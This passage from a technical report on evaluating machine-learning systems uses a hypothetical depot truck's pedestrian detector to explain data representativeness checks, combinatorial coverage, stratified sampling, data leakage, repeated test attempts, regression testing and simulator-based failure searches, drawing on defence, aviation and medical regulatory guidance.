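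The opposite error, a missing label, is harder to notice. A labeller who works from the camera's own pictures may overlook a worker in dark clothes at night, and the model may well overlook the same worker for the same reason. Without a label, the test doesn't count the model's miss. Two labellers working separately will catch some of these cases, but they will tend to overlook the same things. Staged encounters avoid the problem because the testers know where the person stood. Testers can also label recordings using a second instrument, such as a thermal camera, that detects what the truck's camera can't.

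A US Department of Defense guidebook lists labelling errors as a data fault, along with corrupted records, missing fields, deliberate poisoning by an attacker, and classes that appear too rarely or too often. The guidebook calls one result of the last fault "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes, and too few without them, reports giraffes that aren't there.

The truck's contractor could easily cause this by collecting mostly pictures with people in them. It has good reason to collect them, since the camera's ordinary pictures include too few people for a model to learn from. But the training data also needs plenty of empty road, and testers need far more of it to measure needless stops. Suppose the model reports a person in 1 of every 10,000 empty pictures. At 20 pictures a second, that is about seven false alarms an hour, enough to make the truck useless.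 Testers would most likely see none in a test set with 2,000 empty pictures. They therefore need a set of encounters with people to count misses, and many hours of uneventful driving to count false alarms.

### Comparing the data with the target frequencies

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed their method on two neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They had 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each network. Their check first tests whether the data are representative, then whether they are complete. If the data fail either step, engineers add more and run the check again.

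The argument for checking representativeness first is that data added to correct the proportions would change the mix of combinations and so invalidate an earlier completeness check. This argument is weak if completeness only requires at least one case of each combination, since adding data can't remove a combination already there. The reverse problem is more serious, because data added to cover rare combinations will disturb the proportions, and each pass through the two checks may partly undo the last.

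In the first step, engineers compare the data with the target distribution for one parameter at a time. They divide the parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and the parameter fails if any bin is empty. Otherwise, they measure how far the proportion of data in each bin differs from the target.

**Why the chi-squared test failed.** The usual tool for this comparison is the chi-squared test. If n is the number of data points, pᵢ the target share of bin i, and Oᵢ the number of points observed in it, the test computes:

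χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

A large χ² means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But for any fixed difference in proportions, χ² grows with n. Suppose 20 percent of the truck's encounters should be at night and 21 percent of those in the data are. With 1,000 encounters, χ² is 0.6, well below the usual cut-off of 3.8, so the data pass. With a million, χ² is 625 and the data fail, although the one-point difference matters no more than before.

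Stefani and colleagues had this problem with the time remaining until the two aircraft are closest. Their scenarios spread this time almost evenly, as the target required, but the test rejected the data at every number of bins they tried. Sample size may not be the only reason. The test assumes independent observations, but the rows are successive snapshots of simulated flights, so they are linked in the same way as the truck's video frames.

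**The two replacements.** The study uses two measures that don't grow with the size of the data set. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) the share in the data:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the two match, and it rises steeply when the data contain little or nothing from a bin that the target says is common. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the study gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. The second measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of χ²/n. The study proposes these ratings:

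| Rating | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if both ratings are good enough for its importance to safety, for instance "good" or better. Suppose 70 percent of the truck's encounters happen by day, 10 percent at dusk and 20 percent at night, but the contractor's data are 90 percent day, 5 percent dusk and 5 percent night. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.17, which rates as moderate, while V is 0.44, which rates as a fail. Under either rating, the contractor needs more night data. The ratings differ because the two scales come from separate conventions, and both are meant as engineering guidance with no regulatory force.

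Four of the eight parameters passed: the time to closest approach in each of the two systems, the distance to the other aircraft and the other aircraft's speed. The other four had empty bins. The worst was the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent, with only 64 percent of its bins filled and a divergence of 1.55. Relative altitude shows how data can span a range without representing it. The data covered 93 percent of the permitted range and filled 90 percent of the bins, but most of the data points had the two aircraft within 500 feet of the same altitude, and the target distribution was much wider. Relative altitude therefore clearly failed, with a divergence of 1.04.

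That failure may be partly due to the target. The paper assumed a broad bell curve for altitude because it had no operational records, and it acknowledges that real encounters cluster near small altitude differences. Operational records might show that the data were closer to reality than the target was.

The published values of V also look too small. When two distributions are this close, the divergence is normally about half of V squared. V for distance should therefore be around 0.2, given a divergence of 0.0236, but the study reports 0.0212. A tester who adopts the method should recalculate V before relying on the method's ratings.

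Even a correct calculation would not reveal missing combinations of conditions, because this step covers each parameter separately. The truck's data could contain the right shares of rain and night driving but include no rainy nights.

**The regulator's objectives.** The study links its method to three items in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency:

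- DA-04 asks developers to state their requirements for data quality, including completeness and representativeness.
- DM-07-2 asks for evidence that the data follow the prescribed distribution, and suggests the chi-squared test among other methods.
- DM-08 asks them to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain.

None of these sets a numerical threshold. The document is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

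### Covering combinations

Testers can rarely try every combination, but they can cover every pair of conditions with surprisingly few tests. Suppose the truck's list has three kinds of weather, two light levels and two road types. There are twelve full combinations, and six tests cover every pair:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Gravel road |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Depot yard |
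| 3 | Rain | Day | Depot yard |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Gravel road |
| 5 | Fog | Day | Gravel road |
| 6 | Fog | Night | Depot yard |

A test set that covers every pair of settings includes each kind of weather with each light level and each road type, and each light level with each road type. The more conditions there are, the more tests this saves compared with testing every combination. The earlier example of ten conditions with five settings each has millions of combinations but only 1,125 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs.

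Testing every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that occurs only when three are present. If the truck's model fails only in fog at night on gravel roads, where headlights light up both the fog and the pale road, it will pass all six tests. Testers can instead cover every combination of three or four conditions, but this takes more tests.

EASA asks developers in its guidance to evaluate a model's performance on data that cover all pairs of parameters. A companion study from the German Aerospace Center, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), sets a stricter standard of at least one case in every relevant combination of bins. The study applies this standard to the network that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. Dividing relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own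 vertical speed into 32 and the seconds remaining into 60 gives 192,000 combinations.

The study excludes combinations judged harmless. If two aircraft are 1,000 feet apart in height with ten seconds left, they can't come dangerously close, because at the maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute they can close only 533 feet. The study also excludes aircraft that are moving apart vertically, which is less well justified, since a descending aircraft can start to climb a few seconds later. That leaves 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent.

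The simulations had another purpose, so their poor coverage is unsurprising, but the result shows that the size of a data set does not reliably indicate its coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulated flights.

Even full coverage would be only modest evidence of the model's reliability. A combination counts as covered once it contains a single data point, whether or not the model answered correctly. If the model answered that one point correctly, its failure rate for the combination could still be as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. One bin also holds all nine values of the previous advice given to the pilot, which the system uses to avoid contradicting itself from one moment to the next. A covered combination may therefore have been tested with only one of the nine values.

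### Frequencies or combinations

Wiesbrock objects to using combinatorial selection to measure accuracy, arguing that without the real frequencies, the result is not valid for the intended use. In the six truck tests above, a third of the cases are in fog, although fog accounts for only 5 percent of encounters, so a miss rate from these tests does not reflect actual conditions at the depot.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) tests a model that classifies pictures of pedestrians and whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5 percent. Test sets that gave every combination of labels equal weight produced clearly different figures. Sets that matched the frequency of each label came much closer to the developer's figure, and sets that also modelled the dependencies between labels came closer still. It made little difference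 whether the frequencies came from the data set itself or from estimates based on public statistics and the researchers' own experience, which is encouraging for a buyer who has only rough figures. However, the test pictures came from the developer's training data, so the experiment shows that frequency-based sampling can reproduce the developer's figure, but not whether the model would be as accurate on the street.

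In its guidance, EASA asks for representative test data, but also for coverage of all pairs and special tests in adverse conditions such as fog and snow. These two demands conflict only if testers try to meet both with a single unweighted average. Testers can use representative data to estimate how often the truck will miss people overall, and combinatorial data to check whether there is any condition in which it detects them poorly.

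A random sample is a poor way to answer the second question. If 5 percent of encounters are in fog, 299 random encounters contain about 15 in fog. If the model misses no one in those 15, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its miss rate in fog is below 18 percent. A model that misses 15 percent of people in fog would miss no one in 15 such encounters about one time in eleven. The sample may contain no examples of rarer conditions. If one encounter in a thousand involves a person crouching in fog at night, 299 random encounters will include no such case about three times out of four.

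Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest stratified sampling, which can serve both purposes. Testers choose how many cases to run in each condition, then weight the results by the real frequencies. A standard rule called Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of tests by making the number in each condition proportional to:

φᵢ √(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ))

The paper prints this rule without the square root, which would put too many tests in the conditions with high failure rates. Suppose early trials suggest that the truck's model misses 10 percent of people in fog and 0.5 percent elsewhere. With the square root, the rule would put about 366 of 2,000 encounters in fog, while a random sample would have about 100. If the model then missed 37 people in fog and 8 in the other 1,634 encounters, the raw miss rate would be 2.25 percent. Weighting each condition by its real frequency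 would give a miss rate of 0.97 percent.

That is just inside the 1 percent limit, but too close to it to count as proof. The government also now knows that the truck misses one person in ten in fog, so it can set a separate limit for fog or take fog back out of the operational design domain.

### Filling the gaps with real and synthetic data

When the comparison reveals a gap, the best remedy is usually to collect more real data, but some gaps matter more than others. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, offers a way to rank gaps in training data. The method represents each moment of driving as a network of lanes, vehicles and crossings, and counts how often situations such as entering a roundabout occur. If a situation occurs c times and engineers want at least n examples, its coverage is min(n, c)/n. The method then multiplies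 coverage by one minus a complexity score, on the assumption that a model needs more examples to learn a complicated scene than a simple one.

The truck's contractor could use the same approach to find that it has thousands of pictures of people walking along empty roads but few of people stepping out between parked vehicles. But it would do better to count encounters than snapshots. Braat and colleagues count snapshots taken every half second, which are no more independent than the truck's video frames.

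Real data can be slow or dangerous to collect. The depots may have fog on only ten mornings a year, and testers can't safely ask a volunteer to fall in front of a moving truck. Developers then turn to synthetic data, a term that the Department of Defense applies to any examples that don't come directly from the real world. They may alter real pictures, blend several together or render new ones in a simulator. Rendered scenes also solve the labelling problem, because the software places the person and records the exact position.

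The main risk of synthetic pictures is that a model learns from features that exist only in them. If the contractor's software leaves a slight halo around each person when it adds fog to clear pictures, the model may learn to find halos. It will then score well on synthetic fog but badly on real fog. The Department of Defense notes that developers usually don't know beforehand which relationships in the data a model will rely on, so they can't simply check that the important ones are right.

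The guidebook recommends several indirect checks. Principal components analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most, and testers can run it separately on the real and synthetic pictures. Very different results suggest a flaw in the synthetic data, although similar results don't rule one out. During training, developers should watch for a growing gap between the model's performance on synthetic pictures and on real ones. They can also use diagnostic tools to see whether the model relies on the same features in both. In the fog example, such a tool might show that the model relies on the halo.

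For military systems, someone must also approve the data for a specific use. If a simulator produced the data, the simulator may need its own approval for that use. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on meeting its requirements for checking data.

The most direct way to check synthetic data is to run the model on some real cases and compare the results. If the model misses 10 percent of people in synthetic fog, the government could stage 60 encounters on real foggy mornings and see whether it misses about six. Six misses would be reassuring, but they would fit any true miss rate from about 4 to 20 percent. Synthetic fog is therefore more useful for training and for finding weaknesses than for proving that the truck meets a strict limit.

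### Failures from unrepresentative data

In December 2021, Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force target recogniser that performed poorly when conditions changed. The developers had trained the model on images from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. On images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the model was right only about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was about 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. Sorting the training images by viewing angle and number of targets would have revealed the gap before anyone ran the model, because there would have been no near-vertical views.

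Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software, sold US hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on records from three health systems and reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how reliably it ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, where the model scored 0.63. At an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

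The gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan team's is probably due in part to unrepresentative patients, but some of it may come from the labels, because the two defined sepsis differently. A buyer who had only Epic's figures could not have separated these causes or known that either existed. The Michigan team found the problem by testing the model on records from the hospital where doctors were using it.

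## Repeating the cycle of training and testing

When a test exposes a weakness, such as the truck's 10 percent miss rate in fog, the contractor usually adds data, retrains the model and tests it again, perhaps dozens of times before delivery. Each round can improve the model, but the contractor also learns something about the test. A pass in the twentieth round is therefore weaker evidence than a pass in the first, unless the two parties control who uses which data and how often.

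### One round of the cycle

Suppose the contractor has recordings of 10,000 encounters with people. It first sets aside 2,000 of them, or 20 percent, as test data. The usual share is 10 to 30 percent. A smaller share would leave more encounters for training but make the test result less precise. If the model misses 1 percent of people, a test on 1,000 encounters would produce about ten misses, but the count could range from four to seventeen by chance alone.

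The contractor uses 6,400 of the remaining encounters for training and 1,600 for validation. Developers use the validation data to tune settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a neural network.

They also choose a detection threshold. The truck's model gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1 and reports a person only if the score is above the threshold. At 0.7, the model might miss 32 of the 1,600 people and cause one needless stop per 100 hours of driving. At 0.5, it might miss 16 and cause four stops, and at 0.3, it might miss 8 and cause thirty. If the contract allows ten needless stops per 100 hours, the contractor will choose 0.5. The Department of Defense advises testers to check with the eventual users that a model has the right balance of misses and false alarms, and warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none.

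The contractor now runs the chosen version on the 2,000 test encounters, and it misses 30 people, or 1.5 percent, compared with 1 percent on the validation data. The difference may be chance, or the contractor may have picked settings that happened to suit the validation data. Engineers sort the misses by condition and find that 18 of them involve crouching people, who appear in only 200 of the test encounters. Most of these 18 people were partly hidden by a wheel, and the training data contain only a few dozen such cases. The contractor stages 500 more, labels them, retrains the model and tests it again.

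This second test is already weaker than the first, because the engineers studied the misses in the test data and let those encounters influence the model. Testing on them again no longer measures how the model handles cases that had no influence on it. The engineers could instead have studied the 16 validation misses, which would probably have pointed to the same fault, and kept the test data for a version they believed was finished.

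### Cross-validation

A single validation set of 1,600 encounters gives a rough score, because it contains only about 16 misses. K-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. Developers divide the 8,000 training and validation encounters into k equal groups, called folds. They train a model on all the folds except one, measure it on the fold they left out, and repeat this until each fold has served once for validation. If Eⱼ is the miss rate on fold j, the overall score is the average:

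(1/k) Σ Eⱼ

With five folds, the truck's score would be based on all 8,000 encounters and about 80 misses. The differences between folds are also informative. If the five miss rates were 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.7 percent, the contractor should find out what is unusual about the last fold.

The main drawback of cross-validation is computing time, since comparing twenty combinations of settings on five folds takes 100 training runs. Developers also still need the test data to measure how well the final model works. They usually train that model on all 8,000 encounters after choosing the settings, so cross-validation hasn't tested it.

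### The four military data sets

*DoD Manual 5000.101* mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It divides a programme's data into four sets:

| Data set | Use | What a good score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the parameters | The model can reproduce answers it has already seen |
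| Validation | Tuning settings and comparing versions | One version is probably better than another |
| Test, shared with developers | Measuring the trained model | The model handles new cases like its training data, if nobody has tuned it to them |
| Independent test, withheld from developers | Checking performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | The model handles cases that could not have influenced it |

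A poor training score can be more informative than a good one. If the truck's model still misses many people in its training pictures, the model may be too simple, or many of the labels may be wrong.

The Department of Defense has developers and testers share the third set so that they evaluate the model consistently. Suppose the contractor reports a miss rate of 0.9 percent, and the government runs the same model on the same recordings and gets 1.6 percent. The recordings can't be the reason for the difference, so the teams may have compressed the pictures differently or disagreed about when a report is too late. But the manual allows the shared set to come from the same population as the training data, so it may have the same gaps.

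The independent set must not share any cases with the other three. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and include familiar and new kinds of cases, along with some faulty inputs. For the truck, it might include a depot the contractor has never visited, people carrying large crates, and pictures partly corrupted by a loose cable. Testers should report these unusual cases separately from ordinary encounters.

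According to the manual, the independent set is also expected to grow more comprehensive over time. This makes scores harder to compare. If the old model missed 1 percent of people in the original set and the new one misses 1.3 percent in a larger set, the new model may be worse or the added encounters may be harder. Testers can find out only by running both models on the same encounters.

### Leakage between data sets

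Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which can raise the model's test score because it has in effect already seen some of the cases. This can easily happen by accident with video. The contractor might shuffle the pictures from every encounter and put 80 percent in the training data and 20 percent in the test data. For almost any test picture, there is then a 96 percent chance that the training data contain a picture taken a twentieth of a second before or after it, so the model can score well by remembering the scene. To prevent this, the contractor should put each whole encounter in either the training data or the test data.

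Medical images have the same problem. Suppose each patient in a collection has four chest X-rays and developers split the images at random, again with 80 percent for training. More than 99 percent of the test images will come from patients who also have at least one image in the training data. The model may then recognise a patient's ribs or pacemaker rather than the disease, so developers need to keep all of a patient's images in the same set.

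How strictly to separate the training and test data depends on where the system will work. The truck's model might miss 0.2 percent of people when the contractor splits the data by picture, 1 percent when it splits by encounter, and 2.5 percent when it keeps entire depots out of training. The government should use the 1 percent figure if the truck will serve only depots in the recordings, and the 2.5 percent figure if it plans to send the truck to new ones.

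Data preparation can also cause leakage. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing lists splitting the data as the last step, after filling in missing values and creating synthetic examples. A contractor that followed this order literally could add fog to a clear picture, then put the foggy copy in the training data and the original in the test data. It is safer to split the real data first and make synthetic copies only from the training portion.

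Testers can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. For near copies, they can use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, find the training picture closest to each test picture, and inspect the most similar pairs by eye. In 2020, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler searched for near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of small pictures, and found that 3.3 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10 percent in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training data.

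A search for similar pictures won't show that the same worker appears in different clothes in both the training data and the independent test set, so testers also need to compare dates, places, encounter numbers and patient records. The manual requires programmes to give government testers access to the training data, so they can check it against the test set without showing that set to the contractor. The check is worthwhile even when the developers are competent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that reviewers had found leakage in 294 scientific papers across 17 fields.

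### Repeated attempts at the same test

Even without leakage, a contractor that may keep trying will eventually pass by luck. A truck model with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through the 299-encounter test. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions, none better than the last, and the government stages 299 new encounters for each. The chance that at least one version passes is:

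1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Using new encounters for each test doesn't solve this problem, because the problem comes from the number of attempts. The government has to make each test harder. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 20 attempts, it can allow a risk of 0.25 percent in each, which requires 597 encounters without a miss. For three attempts, each test requires 408 encounters without a miss.

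This arrangement can also be fairer to a good contractor. A model that misses 0.1 percent of people has a 74 percent chance of passing a single test of 299 encounters. If it has up to three attempts, each with 408 new encounters, its chance of passing rises to 96 percent, while the risk of accepting a model at the 1 percent limit stays within 5 percent. The parties have to agree on the number of attempts before the first one, and the contractor can't leave failed attempts out of the count.

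Reusing the same 299 encounters lets the contractor tune the model to them. If the government tells the contractor which three people the model missed, the contractor can add similar pictures and retrain. The next version may detect all three and pass, although its miss rate on other encounters has barely changed. Reporting only the total number of misses reveals less, but a contractor can still try many small changes and keep those that lower the total. Testers can limit the number of submissions, or replace the encounters after each formal test and move the old ones into the shared set.

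In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse withheld data, called the reusable holdout. Applied to the truck, it would work as follows:

1. The contractor submits a model, and software measures its miss rate on both the training data and the withheld data.
2. If the two rates are close, the software returns only the training figure, so the contractor learns almost nothing new about the withheld data.
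3. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the software returns the withheld figure with some random noise added and deducts one answer from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the government needs new data.

The researchers tried this on simulated data with random labels, which no model could predict with more than 50 percent accuracy. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary withheld set to choose variables got a model that appeared to be over 60 percent accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50 percent.

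The method works better for large data sets than for the truck's test. The noise and the threshold have to be large enough to hide individual cases, but the limit on the truck's miss rate is only 1 percent. In a set of 299 encounters, one miss changes the rate by a third of a percentage point. The government would need many thousands of withheld encounters to hide the effect of each one and still measure such a low rate.

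### Evidence that reuse did less harm than expected

Researchers had used the same public image tests for years, so many expected some of the reported progress to be false. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests carried over to the new ones. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old tests, the newer models should have lost their lead.

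The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the fall on ImageNet to a statistical bias in how the new set was selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 percentage points unexplained. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also found little sign of serious overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organisers rank them on another. One likely reason is that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty models give far fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky score.

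This evidence is much more reassuring about the ranking of models than about whether a model meets a strict safety limit. If reuse made a model look half a percentage point better, a researcher could still tell an image classifier at 75 percent from one at 80 percent, but a model that misses 1.5 percent of people would appear to the truck's buyer to meet a 1 percent limit. The rebuilt tests also show that two teams following nearly the same instructions can produce test sets of quite different difficulty.

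In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two language models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A developer that publishes only its best result benefits from luck, as the truck's contractor would if it reported one pass and left out 19 failures.

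### Regression testing after each change

Suppose the truck's old model missed 10 people in 1,000 test encounters and the retrained model misses 8 in the same tests. The total has improved, but the old model detected 5 of those 8 people. Retraining has therefore corrected 7 misses and introduced 5 new ones.

These figures provide almost no evidence that the new model is better. If retraining had only shifted the misses at random, a split at least as uneven as seven to five would occur about 77 percent of the time. The five new misses may still reveal a serious fault. If four of them involve people standing behind trailers, the government can no longer rely on its earlier finding that the truck detects people there.

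Some changes may come from chance variation between training runs rather than from the new data. The contractor can measure this variation by retraining on the old data and counting how many results change. If that retraining creates four new misses, engineers are unlikely to find the cause of the five by studying the added pictures. The delivered model would still miss those people, so the government should judge it on all eight.

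Testers usually keep a list of past failures and retest them after every change. The list becomes less useful if the contractor trains on the same recordings, because the model may overfit to them. A better test of the crouching fault would use different people crouching behind different wheels. The contract could require an explanation of every new miss, in addition to separate limits for each important group.

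The Department of Defense requires test plans to state when and how often developers will train the model, including during test events, and which regression tests will follow. Testers must automate these tests as far as possible. Software can rerun thousands of recordings overnight, but crews still have to stage trials with the real truck. Testers must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. Returning to the old truck model would correct the five new misses but bring back the seven old ones.

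The cycle of training and testing continues after delivery. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that keeping AI-enabled systems working in the field will require monitoring and regression testing. A buyer that budgets only for initial testing may be unable to check later updates.

### Fast retraining in the US Navy

The US Navy uses underwater drones to search for mines, and the drones' models need frequent retraining because a mine looks different on sand than among rocks or debris. In 2022, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, began Project AMMO to speed up retraining. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, names five companies that built tools to modify, track and redeploy the models.

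Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying an updated model used to take six months and now took less than a week. The Navy can send the update to a surfaced drone instead of taking the drone out of the water. The officials also said the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors.

One of the companies, Domino Data Lab, has since received $16.5 million to continue the work and extend it beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that a company executive said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year.

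These figures measure how quickly the Navy can update its models, but neither Bloomberg nor Stone reports how many mines the updated models miss. Testing could easily take longer than retraining. The Navy would need 29 independent trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that a model misses fewer than 10 percent of mines on a new seabed, and 59 to show that it misses fewer than 5 percent. It could prepare recordings or practice mines in advance, but these would have to resemble the new mines and the new seabed.

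Domino's software also lets the Navy monitor models in the field and correct their failures. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because a sailor can look at the reported object and see that it is, say, a fish trap. Misses are harder to find, because sailors might never look at a picture in which the model reported nothing. The Navy could find some misses by having sailors review a random sample of those pictures.

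Monitoring can also show when a model needs retraining. Engineers compare recent inputs with the original data to detect drift, a decline in performance as the conditions of use change. This can reveal that drones are now passing over rock instead of sand, but testers still need labelled examples to find out whether the model misses more mines there.

### Approving medical retraining in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation for a significant change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan,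 the maker can make those changes without another submission. FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA have also agreed on five guiding principles for such plans.

In an earlier version of the guidance, the FDA recommends that makers state in advance what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs. They should also set the acceptance criteria and explain how they will keep the test data away from developers. If makers plan to reuse test data, the agency asks how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

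The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, so that small declines don't add up unnoticed. If the truck's contractor could release any model whose miss rate was at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous version's, ten updates could raise the rate from 1 to 2 percent without breaking the rule.

When a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the planned change. This exception is reasonable if a scanner broke down during the test, but a maker could also use it to gain extra attempts. Reviewers therefore need to see the record of failures as well as the final pass.

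The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action. The planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A government could set similar terms for the truck. The contractor could then retrain the model on more examples of crouching workers and release it if it passed the agreed tests, but would need new approval to operate the truck in snow, which is outside its operational design domain.

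## Searching for failures that ordinary test data miss

The truck's 299 encounters can show roughly how often its camera model misses people. To find out what makes it miss them, testers have to choose difficult cases, because a random sample contains few examples of the rarer conditions.

Testers can choose such cases by covering every pair of listed conditions, but this finds only problems that involve conditions somebody thought to list. They can also generate new cases by altering recordings or searching in a simulator.

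### Altering and comparing inputs

The simplest method is to corrupt inputs. Testers take labelled recordings, add blur, rain or sensor noise at several strengths, and measure the model's miss rate at each strength. Suppose the truck's model misses 10 people in 1,000 clear recordings, 11 with two pixels of blur, 13 with four and 70 with six. Because misses rise sharply between four and six pixels, the testers can then drive the truck over rough gravel at 40 km/h to measure how much blur its camera produces.

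Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested two driving systems in simulated heavy weather. They took 776 short clips from drives that had ended without an accident and added cloud, fog, rain and wet roads. The cars had 46 collisions, of which 34 were sideways collisions with other vehicles, 8 were with pedestrians and 4 were from behind. The researchers attribute the collisions from behind partly to the cars driving too slowly. A test that only counted missed objects in corrupted pictures would not have revealed the slow driving.

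Metamorphic testing can find errors without labelled data. Testers change an input in a way whose effect on the right answer they already know. For example, mirroring a picture doesn't remove a person from it, so the rule is that the truck's model should report someone in both versions or in neither. If the model breaks the rule, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Testers can run this check on thousands of hours of unlabelled video. However, a model that misses the person in both versions passes, and a badly chosen rule produces false alarms, for example if testers darken a picture until nobody could see the person. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that testers need to know the subject well to choose good rules.

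Differential testing also works without labels. Testers give the same input to two or more models built for the same task and collect the cases where the models disagree. If the truck's model and another model that detects people disagree on 2,000 of a million pictures, people can inspect those 2,000 instead of all million. People still have to judge each case, because the model in the minority may be right. The method misses any mistake that all the models make, and the studies of reused image tests suggest that such shared mistakes are common.

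Fuzz testing starts from a few ordinary inputs and changes them at random, many thousands of times. In ordinary software, testers use it to find inputs that crash the program or expose a security flaw. For the truck, a fuzzer might send half-empty pictures or files of the wrong size. Some fuzzers for neural networks track which parts of the network each input activates and use this to guide further changes. A fuzzer also needs a rule for what counts as a failure, because a missed person is harder to recognise than a program crash. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe one project that used metamorphic rules for this purpose and found critical errors in an obstacle detector for driverless vehicles.

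### A search for the truck's nearest accident

A simulator lets testers search more systematically. They provide a type of scenario, the range of each setting and a way to score how close each run comes to an accident. The search program returns the settings of the runs that came closest, including any that ended in one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) searches this way for failures in which a car doesn't brake properly for a crossing pedestrian. It varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross.

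Suppose the truck's testers want to know whether it can hit a person who steps out from behind a parked trailer and stops in its path. They vary the truck's speed, the distance at which the person appears and the height of the sun. The score is the gap left between truck and person when the truck stops. The search then works as follows:

1. The program runs some random scenarios and records the gap in each.
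2. It keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps.
3. It makes new scenarios by combining their settings and changing some of them slightly.
4. It runs the new scenarios and repeats the process until the computing time runs out.

The table shows a few of the runs. Once the model detects the person, the brakes slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second.

| Round | Speed | Person appears at | Sun above horizon | Time to report | Gap left |
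|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km/h | 30 m | 50° | 0.3 s | 25.2 m |
| 1 | 36 km/h | 30 m | 40° | 0.3 s | 17.0 m |
| 1 | 30 km/h | 25 m | 10° | 0.9 s | 10.6 m |
| 2 | 36 km/h | 25 m | 10° | 0.9 s | 6.0 m |
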